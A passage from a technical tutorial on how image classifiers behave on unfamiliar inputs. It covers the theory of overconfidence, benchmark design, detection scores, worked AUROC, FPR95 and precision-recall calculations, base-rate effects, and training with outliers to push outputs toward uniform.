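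Hein and colleagues prove that confidence approaches 1 in this way along almost every ray, for any number of classes. Their main condition is that no two classes have the same linear function apart from the constant, which they consider very likely to hold in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method that divides all logits by one fitted number, doesn't prevent the effect. Dividing by 2 in the example only means that *a* must be twice as large to reach the same confidence.

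Softmax alone doesn't cause this behaviour. Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, which compute each logit from how close the input is to the training examples. When an input is far from all of them, every logit is close to zero, so softmax gives each class a probability of about 1/K.

The ReLU theorem is limited in practice because pixel values have a maximum, so real images can't be scaled forever. To test how much this matters, Hein and colleagues multiplied noise images until confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network. They then clipped the pixel values to the permitted range. If the original values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a factor of 8 pushes about seven in eight of them to the maximum, which leaves a valid but mostly white image. Across four datasets, the networks' confidence was still above 95% on at least 98.7%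 of these images.

Many newer networks also include layer normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a layer to a standard average and spread. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that one such step keeps a network's expected output within a fixed bound, however far the input is from the training data. The proof covers infinitely wide networks trained to predict a number. In small experiments, the outputs of ordinary ReLU networks continued in a straight line beyond the training data, while those of networks with layer normalisation levelled off. A bound on a classifier's logits doesn't guarantee low confidence, because even moderate logits can produce high confidence. In the two-class example, logits of 15 and 5 give a confidence of 0.99995.

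### Why confidence often falls instead

Kang and colleagues tested the opposite idea, that outputs drift toward the best constant guess (for CIFAR-10, the uniform distribution) as inputs become less familiar. They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text. The test sets included corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, sketches and artistic versions of ImageNet classes, household objects in different visual styles, skin images from other countries, and product reviews by new users. These are all covariate shifts, so the experiments don't directly show what happens with new classes.

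For classifiers, they measured the distance between the network's output *p* and the best constant guess *c* with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,c)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{c_k}$$

When *c* is uniform over ten classes, this distance equals 2.30 minus the entropy of the output. An output with 0.99 on dog and the rest spread evenly has a distance of 2.22, an even split between cat and dog has 1.61, and the uniform output has 0. Kang and colleagues plotted the average distance for each test set against the OOD score. The average generally fell as the score rose. This held for the two main network designs, convolutional networks and transformers, and for three training losses.

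The evidence is weaker for the reviews. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had classified wrongly. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could itself move the average toward the constant guess.

Kang and colleagues explain the drift by how the networks process features. Each layer multiplies its input features by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. After training, the weights respond strongly to only a few directions in the feature space. Features from familiar images lie mostly along those directions, but features from unfamiliar images lie less along them, so they shrink in the later layers and the biases determine more of the output. When Kang and colleagues replaced the features at a late layer with zeros, the biases alone produced an output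 close to the best constant guess.

If all the biases are equal, shrinking the features has the same effect as scaling down the logits in the earlier dog-and-cat example. Halving the features' contribution lowers the confidence in dog from 0.66 to 0.37, and removing it lowers the confidence to 0.10.

Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. When they altered images of digits to mislead the network, a technique known as an adversarial attack, the features grew instead of shrinking, and the outputs moved away from the constant guess. A network that estimated age from photographs of faces drifted toward the constant guess when the photographs were blurred, but away from it when they contained scattered noisy pixels. It predicted higher ages as the noise increased, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Kang and colleagues say they can't yet predict when the drift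 will occur or how strong it will be.

The drift can still be useful. Kang and colleagues' reward-predicting networks, described earlier, abstained more often as images became less familiar. They scored much better than ordinary classifiers, but the ordinary classifiers never learned to abstain. In a fairer comparison, the reward-predicting networks came reasonably close to a reference method that used the unfamiliar test data to set its threshold.

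A constant output can also be confident. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves that tabular foundation models, which predict missing labels in a table from the labelled rows supplied with it, give one constant prediction for all inputs sufficiently far from the familiar data. The proof assumes that the model weights all the familiar examples about equally for such inputs, which already removes most of the input's influence. The result does not require the constant prediction to be uniform across classes, so it could be a confident prediction of one class.

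### How both results can be true

Both results come from how the size of the features affects the logits. In the dog example, doubling the features' contribution instead of halving it raises confidence to 0.88. Multiplying an image by a large enough number makes the differences between logits grow. Blurring a photograph or replacing it with a sketch keeps the pixels in their normal range and often shrinks the features. An adversarial attack also keeps the pixels in range, but it searches for changes that affect the network strongly.

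*Exactness at Inference* (2026) likewise treats both results as correct in their own settings. One reason it gives is that softmax probabilities can't grow without limit. This doesn't resolve the conflict for a classifier, because Hein and colleagues' result only requires confidence to approach 1, which softmax allows. Its other reasons, the bounds from normalisation layers and the growing influence of biases, are more relevant.

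A network's confidence can drift in the direction that Kang and colleagues describe and still stay far above that of a random guess. One of their datasets was Living-17, which has seventeen animal categories and tests on subtypes missing from training. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained a network of the same design, ResNet-18, on this benchmark. Its accuracy fell from 90.1% on familiar subtypes to 61.4% on new ones, and its average confidence fell from 94.0% to 86.0%. A uniform guess among seventeen categories has a confidence of about 6%, so the network's confidence moved less than a tenth of the way there.

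An average can also hide many confident errors. Suppose a model receives 1,000 photographs of apples and has a confidence of 0.99 on half of them and 0.10 on the rest. Its average confidence is about 0.55, well below the 0.95 it has on familiar photographs. With an answering threshold of 0.8, it still gives 500 wrong answers. The plot should therefore include the share of images above the threshold the developer plans to use.

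### What more recent measurements show

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older designs for ImageNet with three newer ones trained on much larger image collections, and found that the newer networks were underconfident on familiar photographs. ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094.

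As corruption became more severe, calibration error rose for the older networks but fell for the newer ones. According to Hekler and colleagues, the shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups, and in the newer networks this offset the original underconfidence. The lower error therefore doesn't mean that the newer networks recognised the images as unfamiliar. Suppose that corruption lowers a network's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.70 and its confidence from 0.77 to 0.69. The gap shrinks from 0.09 to 0.01 even though confidence fell only half as far as accuracy.

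By the same arithmetic, recalibration can make calibration worse under corruption. If a developer first corrects the network's confidence to 0.86 on clean photographs, and that confidence then falls by the same 0.08 on corrupted ones, the network ends up 0.08 overconfident. Hekler and colleagues observed something similar in EVA, another of the newer networks, whose ECE at the highest severity was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it. The newer networks also lost their advantage when the researchers adapted them to photographs of skin lesions, where calibration error rose along with classification error for every design.

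Networks seem to lose more confidence on corrupted images than on unfamiliar content, even when accuracy falls equally. Su and colleagues tested five designs on new subtypes of known categories, such as new species within a known order of organisms. Accuracy fell by 7 to 40 percentage points, but confidence fell by only 2 to 16. They then corrupted familiar images until accuracy fell by the same amount. For one of the networks, ResNet-50, confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points on the corrupted images and 9.9 on the new subtypes. These networks were trained from scratch. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it.

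Visible damage isn't always enough to lower confidence either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, mostly large pretrained networks, on satellite and aerial photographs. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top of each. On clean images from two datasets of colour photographs, average ECE was about 0.02 both for encoders trained on satellite images and for those trained on everyday photographs. Under severe simulated cloud, it rose to 0.44 for the satellite encoders and 0.25 for the others. At the heaviest level of cloud, average accuracy was 0.15, but a rule that abstained when confidence was low still answered nearly every time. Corruption changed the satellite encoders' features less than the others' but removed as much useful information, which may explain why their confidence stayed high.

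Calibration error can differ widely even for the same kind of shift. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports errors above 55% for uncorrected ImageNet classifiers on sketches. *M-PFT* (2026) reports 3.7% on sketches for a vision-language model, which classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. The 3.7% was measured on classes left out of the model's final tuning, before the paper's own calibration method was applied. These classes were still among the possible answers, so the result is weak evidence of how the model handles images that match none of them.

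Vision-language models can also produce near-random output even on familiar inputs. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that two widely used models, CLIP and SigLIP, give nearly uniform probabilities if softmax is applied directly to their similarity scores. For example, if an image has a similarity of 0.3 with "dog" and 0.2 with each of nine other names, softmax gives "dog" a probability of only 0.11. Multiplying all the scores by 100 before applying softmax raises that probability to 0.9996. A developer who sees a confidence of 0.11 on an apple should check that familiar photographs don't get the same result.

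A network can even be more confident on adversarial images, which someone has altered to fool it, than on clean ones. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested a stability check that needs no labels. They made six mild changes to each image, such as a slight rotation or added blur, and measured how often the answer stayed the same and how much the confidence changed. On clean images, confidence alone was better at identifying wrong answers. For telling adversarial images from clean ones, the stability check had an AUROC of 0.83 and confidence had 0.37. A value below 0.5 means that the adversarial images tended to get higher confidence than the clean ones. The check also helped with noisy photographs, but that benefit didn't carry over to kinds of shift that weren't used to develop it, and the check took 8 to 15 times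 as much computation as reading the confidence once.

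## Measuring whether a model separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs

A plot shows how confident a network is on each set of images, but developers also need numbers to compare models and decide which inputs to reject. They choose test images and a score, set a threshold using only familiar images, and measure how well the score separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They then have to check the confidence itself, because a model can separate the two perfectly while being almost certain of its answers on both.

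### Choosing the test images

For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the familiar images are test photographs not used in training. The unfamiliar images should include near and far sets, with results reported separately, because good results on the easier far sets can hide failures on the near ones. Zhang and colleagues observe that earlier research used mostly far sets. In their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, every group of near sets includes one from the same source as the training images. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the larger Tiny Images collection, so a detector can't tell them apart by style. Zhang and colleagues also excluded two popular sets of resized images because obvious artefacts made them trivial to detect.

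Developers who lack a suitable outside collection can hold out some of their own classes, for example by training on six CIFAR-10 classes and using the other four as unfamiliar inputs. All the images then come from the same source and differ only in content. However, Zhang and colleagues say that so few classes poorly represent real use. The tested network also differs from the one that will be deployed, which will have trained on all ten classes.

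It is harder to decide whether images that look different but still have a right answer should count as familiar. An evaluator who counts cartoons of dogs as unfamiliar penalises a model for confidently and correctly answering "dog", but one who counts them as familiar penalises a model for being unsure about drawings it can't recognise. Zhang and colleagues run two versions of their ImageNet tests. The standard version leaves such images out. The "full-spectrum" version adds corrupted photographs, pictures in other styles and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs to the familiar images, and keeps the unfamiliar images the same. All the methods they tried had serious difficulty with the full-spectrum version.

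Neither version tests whether the model's confidence on cartoons matches its accuracy on them, which is the standard for covariate shift. An evaluator can instead report accuracy and calibration on the cartoons separately, and use only images of new classes as the unfamiliar set.

### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar set

Test sets often contain mistakes. An image in the unfamiliar set may show an object from one of the known classes, and a detector that correctly accepts it then gets an error. Suppose that a detector accepts 95% of familiar images and 10% of truly unfamiliar ones, and that a fifth of the "unfamiliar" test images show familiar objects. The measured share of unfamiliar images accepted is

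$$0.2\times 0.95 + 0.8\times 0.10 = 0.27$$

Even a detector that rejected every truly unfamiliar image would get 0.19. It could improve on that only by rejecting images it should accept.

*In or Out?* (2023) addresses this problem for ImageNet with a test set called NINCO. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and its creators inspected each image to confirm that it showed no ImageNet object. *In or Out?* reports that many detectors worked better than earlier results had suggested, but that many combinations of detector and classifier failed even "unit tests", basic checks that any usable detector should pass.

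In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how much contamination matters. They tested a large ImageNet classifier, EVA02-L, with 21 detection scores and kept the best result for each test set. On 11 popular sets in their original form, the share of unfamiliar images accepted ranged from 1.2% to 48.2% and averaged 22.6%. On 2,715 images from the same sets, checked and cleaned by the NINCO team, the share was 12.2%. The comparison is rough because the cleaned collection contains only a sample of each set and may not weight the sets equally.

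The familiar test images contain errors too. In an earlier project, annotators relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the thousand classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues had people re-examine these using reverse image search and descriptions from a language model. They found that 655 showed something outside the thousand classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". Another 962 did belong to a known class, and 980 remained ambiguous. The earlier annotators had marked 474 images as definitely showing no ImageNet class, but 197 of those did show one, so even careful human checking can leave many mistakes among the difficult images.

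### Tuning without the test outliers

Many detection scores have adjustable settings. If developers choose the settings that work best on the test outliers, the result will be better than they can expect on new kinds of input. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier studies for doing this. For their own benchmark, they set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images for tuning. The Tiny ImageNet images cover 20 categories that don't appear in the final test.

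They apply the same rule to methods that learn from outliers during training. In the first version of OpenOOD, some of the training outliers belonged to the same categories as the test outliers. A network could learn to recognise those categories, which is ordinary classification, and its test results would then be weak evidence of how it treats categories it has never seen.

Using separate categories doesn't remove every advantage, since the tuning images for CIFAR-10 still come from the same collection as one of its near test sets. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object more broadly that tuning on any outliers assumes developers know something about the unfamiliar inputs they will meet. They propose imitating unfamiliar inputs by deleting the correct class's logit from the model's outputs on familiar photographs.

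Suppose that a photograph of a dog has logits of 6 for dog, 3 for cat and 0 for the other eight classes, which gives a confidence of 0.93. Without the dog logit, the largest probability is 0.72, for cat. The method chooses the setting that best separates the original outputs from the altered ones. This takes much less computation than retraining the network without each class in turn, but it is only an approximation, because a network trained without dogs might produce quite different logits for the other classes.

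Park and colleagues' results show how much tuning can matter. Their detector, FOLD, averaged an AUROC of 87.2% over four benchmarks with manually fixed settings and 86.2% with automatic ones. A simple method based on the nearest training examples also scored 86.2%, though that figure comes from OpenOOD v1.5, which provides outliers for tuning. FOLD's advantage over this method therefore came almost entirely from the manual settings.

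Researchers still commonly tune on separate outliers. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which compares 21 detection scores, tunes on both familiar and unfamiliar images. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) repeats the tuning for every benchmark, on the grounds that researchers developed most existing methods on everyday photographs.

### Choosing a score

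An OOD score is any number that helps tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. In this section, a higher score means a more familiar input. Confidence is the simplest choice, but it omits the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The largest logit keeps that information, as does the energy score:

$$S(x)=\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}$$

In the earlier dog-and-cat example, subtracting 4 from every logit left the probabilities unchanged but lowered the largest logit from 4 to 0 and the energy score from 4.4 to 0.4.

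Other scores use the network's features, the internal values from which its last layer computes the logits. The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance from an input's features to those of the closest stored familiar examples. Mahalanobis methods measure the distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for how widely the features spread in each direction. Some methods combine features with logits. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz note that the largest logit needs no extra computation but can keep growing as an input moves away from the training data. Distance methods avoid this problem but need more computation or a store of examples.

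The choice of score also affects what we can conclude about the model from the results. A distance score can separate apples from CIFAR-10 photographs even if the classifier gives every apple a confidence of 0.95. The score is useful for rejecting apples, but its success is not evidence that the classifier's own probabilities are near-random on them.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold should come from familiar images that the network did not train on. Networks are often more confident on their training images, so a threshold based on those would reject too many new photographs. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, follow the usual convention of accepting 95% of familiar inputs. A developer with 1,000 held-out photographs would sort them by score and set the threshold so that 950 pass.

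No unfamiliar images are needed for this step, and the result comes with a guarantee. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, compare the score of a new input with the scores *r* of *n* held-out familiar ones:

$$u=\frac{1+\text{number of held-out scores}\le S(x)}{n+1}$$

The rule is to reject the input if *u* is at most 0.05. With 1,000 held-out photographs, this happens when at most 49 of them have an equal or lower score. The chance of rejecting a new familiar photograph is then at most 5%, if it comes from the same source as the held-out ones. This guarantee does not cover how many unfamiliar inputs the rule will catch.

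A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs overall can also hide large differences between groups. Lee, Park and Kang study object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object before naming it. Their constructed example has equal numbers of small and large boxes, and scores each box by its distance from the training data. Familiar boxes have an average distance of 10 if they are small and 0 if they are large. Unfamiliar boxes of each size are 2 further away on average, and the standard deviation within each group is 1. A single threshold for all boxes rejects about 10% of the small familiar boxes and none of the large boxes, familiar or unfamiliar. Comparing each box only with others of its own size raises the AUROC from 71% to 92%.

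The developer of an image classifier can look for the same problem by calculating the acceptance rate separately for each predicted class, or for daytime and night-time photographs. If the rates differ widely, each group can have its own threshold, as long as the system can identify an input's group when the classifier is in use.

### Computing the measures by hand

Suppose that a ten-class model sees five familiar photographs and four unfamiliar ones, and that the score is its confidence.

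| Kind of input | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.92, 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 |

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of familiar inputs accepted against the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as the threshold moves, but the area can be found by counting pairs. Bitterwolf and colleagues write it as

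$$\text{AUROC}=P\bigl(S(x_{\text{in}})>S(x_{\text{out}})\bigr)+\tfrac12 P\bigl(S(x_{\text{in}})=S(x_{\text{out}})\bigr)$$

There are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar photograph. The familiar photographs at 0.99 and 0.95 each score higher than all four unfamiliar ones. Those at 0.90 and 0.80 each score higher than three, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than two. The familiar photograph therefore scores higher in 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 16/20 = 0.80. An uninformative score would get an AUROC of 0.50 on average.

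FPR95 is the false positive rate, or the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as familiar, when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. With only five familiar photographs, the detector has to accept all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold is 0.60. Two of the four unfamiliar photographs, which scored 0.92 and 0.70, also pass, so FPR95 is 50%.

Zhang and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity because they treat unfamiliar inputs as the positive class. Their false positive rate is the share of familiar inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. In the example, catching all four unfamiliar photographs means rejecting everything up to 0.92, including three of the five familiar photographs, so the rate is 60% instead of 50%. AUROC is the same under both definitions, which makes it easier to compare across papers.

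The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPR, measures how reliable warnings of unfamiliar inputs are. If unfamiliar inputs are the positive class, precision is the share of warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of unfamiliar inputs that trigger a warning. The evaluator goes through the photographs from lowest to highest confidence and records the precision each time another unfamiliar one appears.

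| Unfamiliar photograph reached | Alarms so far | Correct alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.92 | 7 | 4 | 0.57 |

The average of the four precisions, 0.83, is a standard estimate of the area. Unlike AUROC and FPR95, the area depends on how many inputs of each kind the test contains. Replacing each familiar photograph with ten copies leaves the AUROC at 0.80 and FPR95 at 50%, but lowers the precision-recall area to 0.59. This dependence makes areas from different benchmarks hard to compare. OpenOOD v1.5 tests ImageNet models on 45,000 familiar images. Its two near sets contain 49,000 and 5,879 unfamiliar images, which make up 52% and 12% of the images in their respective tests.

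Small test sets also make the measures uncertain. Rozumnyi and colleagues note that, once the threshold is fixed, the standard error of FPR95 on *n* unfamiliar images is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

For the 655 images in Fi-ImageNet-1k, the standard error is at most 1.95 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends less than 3.9 points on either side. A test with only 100 photographs of apples could be off by about 10 points. This calculation treats the images as independent draws from one source, so it doesn't cover uncertainty about whether apples are typical of the unfamiliar inputs the model will receive.

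### Recent benchmark results

OpenOOD v1.5 (2023) remains the most systematic comparison. This table shows some of its AUROC results, in percent, for small networks on CIFAR-10 and a standard 50-layer network on ImageNet. The ASH method sets most of the network's late features to zero before computing the score.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
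| Confidence | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Confidence after temperature scaling | 88.1 | 91.0 | 77.1 | 87.6 |
| Largest logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

No method in the table was best on every dataset. ASH had the highest figures on ImageNet and the lowest on CIFAR-10. Nearest neighbours did best on CIFAR-10 but worse than plain confidence on the near ImageNet sets. A developer therefore can't choose a score based on its results on another dataset. On the near ImageNet sets, the six scores differed by about seven points, and even the best put more than a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order.

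Newer methods have made moderate progress on the same benchmarks. In 2026, Park and colleagues reported that their best method averaged 87.9% AUROC over four datasets, compared with 84.4% for plain confidence and 86.3% for the best earlier method. That method also used manually fixed settings.

Hassan and colleagues report larger gains for Catalyst, which multiplies an existing score by a factor computed from a late layer of the network. On CIFAR-10, their best version for one network reduced average FPR95 from 19.7% to 13.2%, a relative reduction of 32.9%. None of their six unfamiliar sets is a near set, and one is a resized collection that Zhang and colleagues had excluded as too easy. In a separate test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, they found only marginal gains over SCALE, an earlier method.

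Larger and more accurate networks do much better on some difficult sets. In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues reported that EVA02-L had an FPR95 of 16.9% on NINCO but 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, the 655 images that ImageNet had mislabelled. None of the eight classifiers they trained or adapted for ImageNet got below 64.4% on those images. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best of 21 scores after seeing the results on each test set, whereas a developer has to choose one in advance.

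The 65% measures how detectors handle very close lookalikes, so it may not be a typical rate for new classes. Each image is in the set because it was similar enough to a known class for the people who built ImageNet to accept the wrong label. Such lookalikes may be rare in some applications and common in others, such as identifying species.

Vision-language models did somewhat better when they had names for things outside ImageNet's thousand classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues used a language model to list 20 close relatives of each class, then had the detector compare every image with those names as well as the known ones. The best model's FPR95 fell from 71.8% to 51.3%. Supplying the correct names of the unfamiliar objects lowered it to 6.0%. The model's features evidently contained enough information to separate most of the images, but the detector had lacked the right names to compare them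 with.

These results also show why one measure is not enough. EVA02-L had a similar AUROC on Fi-ImageNet-1k (84.2%) and another ImageNet test set (83.3%), but its FPR95 was 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k and 48.2% on the other set. This can happen because AUROC averages over every threshold, while FPR95 describes only the one that accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

### Checking the confidence itself

AUROC, FPR95 and precision-recall area depend only on how the score orders the inputs. Suppose a ten-class model has a confidence of 0.99 on every familiar photograph and 0.98 on every unfamiliar one. Every familiar photograph scores higher than every unfamiliar one, so the AUROC is 1 and the FPR95 is 0%, even though the model is almost certain about photographs that belong to none of its classes.

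More generally, Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scores have the same AUROC on every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Such scores also have the same FPR95. The earlier rescaling formula, which moves the minimum confidence from 1/K to 0, therefore can't change either measure.

Temperature scaling can change them when there are more than two classes, because it can reorder inputs by confidence. For example, two inputs can both have a confidence of 0.50, with the first input's remaining probability on one other class and the second's spread evenly over nine. Dividing the logits by 2 leaves the first at 0.50 and lowers the second to 0.25. Such reordering is why the two confidence rows in the OpenOOD table differ.

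The evaluator has to look at the output's values to tell whether it is near-random. The next table compares the model whose confidence on unfamiliar photographs is 0.98 with one whose confidence on them is 0.10. Both have a confidence of 0.99 on familiar photographs and classify 99% of them correctly. The stream contains 900 familiar photographs and 100 unfamiliar ones, and the probability outside the top class is spread evenly.

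| Measure | Confidence of 0.98 on unfamiliar inputs | Confidence of 0.10 on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FPR95 | 0% | 0% |
| Mean confidence on unfamiliar inputs | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Mean divergence from uniform | 2.16 | 0 |
| Calibration error (ECE) on the whole stream | 0.098 | 0.010 |
| Points with +1 for right, −4 for wrong and a threshold of 0.8 | 455 | 855 |

Mean confidence is the easiest of these measures to interpret, as long as the report also gives 1/K. In the example with nine photographs, the mean is 0.61 on the unfamiliar ones, far above the 1/K floor of 0.10. A histogram is also useful because an average can hide very confident errors. In *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) plots separate histograms for familiar and unfamiliar images.

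The Kullback–Leibler divergence from uniform, from the previous section, uses all K probabilities. If the probability outside the top class is spread evenly, the four unfamiliar photographs have divergences of 1.85, 1.03, 0.51 and 0.15. The average is 0.89, on a scale from 0 to 2.30. Swapping the output and the uniform distribution in the formula gives a different number, so a report should state which version it uses.

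Evaluators have to compute calibration error over familiar and unfamiliar inputs together, and the result depends heavily on the proportions. If half of the inputs were unfamiliar instead of a tenth, the ECE of the overconfident model would rise from 0.098 to 0.49. Evaluators should therefore state the proportions they used and, if they don't know the real ones, try several.

Low mean confidence isn't enough by itself either. The earlier model that gives every class a probability of 0.1 on every input has ideal mean confidence and divergence on unfamiliar inputs, but its AUROC is 0.50.

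Error against coverage connects these measures to the model's answers. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and error is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose that in the nine-photograph example the model classifies every familiar photograph correctly except the one at 0.60. All four answers on unfamiliar photographs are wrong. The evaluator lowers the threshold step by step:

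| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 of 9 (22%) | 0% |
| 0.92 | 3 of 9 (33%) | 33% |
| 0.80 | 5 of 9 (56%) | 20% |
| 0.60 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 43% |
| 0.30 | 9 of 9 (100%) | 56% |

The error jumps at 0.92 because that photograph is unfamiliar. The table also includes misclassifications, which AUROC and FPR95 don't measure. Under both metrics, accepting the misclassified photograph at 0.60 is a success. Huang plots accuracy, calibration error and the detection rate for unfamiliar inputs against the share of familiar inputs that the model answers, which shows how much each improves as the model abstains more often.

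An error-coverage curve still depends only on how the model's confidence ranks the inputs. The model with confidences of 0.99 and 0.98 would have an excellent curve, because it would answer every familiar photograph before any unfamiliar one. A developer who knew this could reject all the unfamiliar photographs by setting the threshold at 0.985, but a user who applied the threshold of 0.8 that follows from the rewards would reject none. The evaluator should therefore also report coverage and error at the threshold people will use.

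### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

AUROC and FPR95 don't show how often an alarm will be right, because that depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a service receives 10,000 photographs, of which 1% are unfamiliar. Its threshold accepts 95% of familiar photographs and 50% of unfamiliar ones (an FPR95 of 50%). It will then flag 495 familiar photographs and 50 unfamiliar ones, so only about 9% of its alarms will be right.

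| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| Unfamiliar | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 9,455 | 545 | 10,000 |

The detector rejects 545 photographs, of which 50, or about 9%, are unfamiliar. A rejected photograph is still much more likely to be unfamiliar than an average one, but familiar photographs are so common that the 5% it wrongly rejects far outnumber the unfamiliar ones it catches.

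In general, if a share π of inputs is unfamiliar, the proportion of correct alarms is

$$\frac{\pi(1-\text{FPR95})}{\pi(1-\text{FPR95})+0.05(1-\pi)}$$

If half the inputs in the stream were unfamiliar, 2,500 of the same detector's 2,750 alarms would be correct, or 91%. A benchmark with roughly equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images can therefore make the alarms look far more reliable than they will be in use.

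Even a detector with an FPR95 of 0% would raise mostly false alarms. It would catch all 100 unfamiliar photographs but still reject 495 familiar ones, so only 17% of its alarms would be right. To reduce false alarms, the developer has to accept more than 95% of familiar inputs. Accepting 99.5% would cut the false alarms to about 50, but the lower threshold would also let more unfamiliar photographs through. FPR95 doesn't measure how many, so the evaluator has to measure that at the new threshold.

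Whether 545 alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the rejected inputs. If a person reviews them, they will check about eleven photographs for each unfamiliar one they find. If the service refuses to answer, it avoids 50 wrong answers but turns away 495 familiar photographs, most of which it would have classified correctly. Suppose it would have been right on 95% of those 495. With the earlier rewards of +1 for a correct answer and −4 for a wrong one, refusing saves 200 points on the unfamiliar photographs but loses about 371 on the familiar ones. The same detector would be worth using if at least about 2% of the photographs were unfamiliar.

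## Training a model to be near-random on unfamiliar inputs

Ordinary training uses only familiar inputs, so it doesn't directly push the output for an apple toward 0.1 for every class. Developers usually fix this by adding unfamiliar images to the training data and lowering the network's confidence on them. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the procedure has five steps:

1. Collect sample outliers, meaning images that show none of the ten classes. They need no labels. In continual learning, stored examples from other tasks can serve.
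2. Train on the familiar photographs as usual, and add a second loss that grows as the output on an outlier moves away from uniform.
3. Choose a weight for the second loss, using validation outliers that are different from both the training outliers and the test outliers.
4. Compare accuracy and calibration on familiar test photographs with those of the same network trained without outliers. Repeat the comparison on corrupted photographs and drawings of the ten classes.
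5. Measure confidence and FPR95 on kinds of unfamiliar image that played no part in training or tuning.

The last two steps are easy to neglect. A network can be near-random on its training outliers and still be confident on every other unfamiliar image. It can also become less accurate on drawings it used to recognise.

### The confidence loss

One choice for the second loss is the penalty in the confidence loss that Lee and colleagues proposed, introduced earlier. For a single outlier, with U as the uniform distribution, it is

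$$D_{\text{KL}}(U\,\|\,p) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k - \ln K$$

The penalty is zero only when the model gives every class a probability of 1/K. If a photograph of an apple gets 0.66 for dog, 0.24 for cat and about 0.01 for each of the other eight classes, the penalty is 1.41.

Training lowers the penalty by following its slope with respect to each logit, which is p_k − 1/K. For the apple, the slope is 0.56 for dog, 0.14 for cat and −0.09 for each of the rest, so a training step lowers the dog logit most and raises the other eight logits slightly. If one step of size 1 acted directly on the logits, the confidence would fall from 0.66 to 0.54. A real step changes the network's weights instead, and these also affect its output on other images. Training on one set of outliers can therefore lower confidence on another, but it can also make the model's output worse on other images.

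### Choosing the outliers

Nobody can collect examples of every kind of input a model might receive, so the choice of outliers matters. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a small two-dimensional experiment. The familiar data are two clusters of points, one per class, inside a square that runs from −50 to 50 in each direction. The researchers trained a small network with the confidence loss and 100 outliers.

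In the first run, they scattered the outliers over the whole square, and the network was still overconfident near the two clusters. In the second run, they drew all 100 outliers from a smaller square running from −20 to 20. The network was then confident only on the clusters and close to 50:50 everywhere else in the large square, including areas that had contained no outliers.

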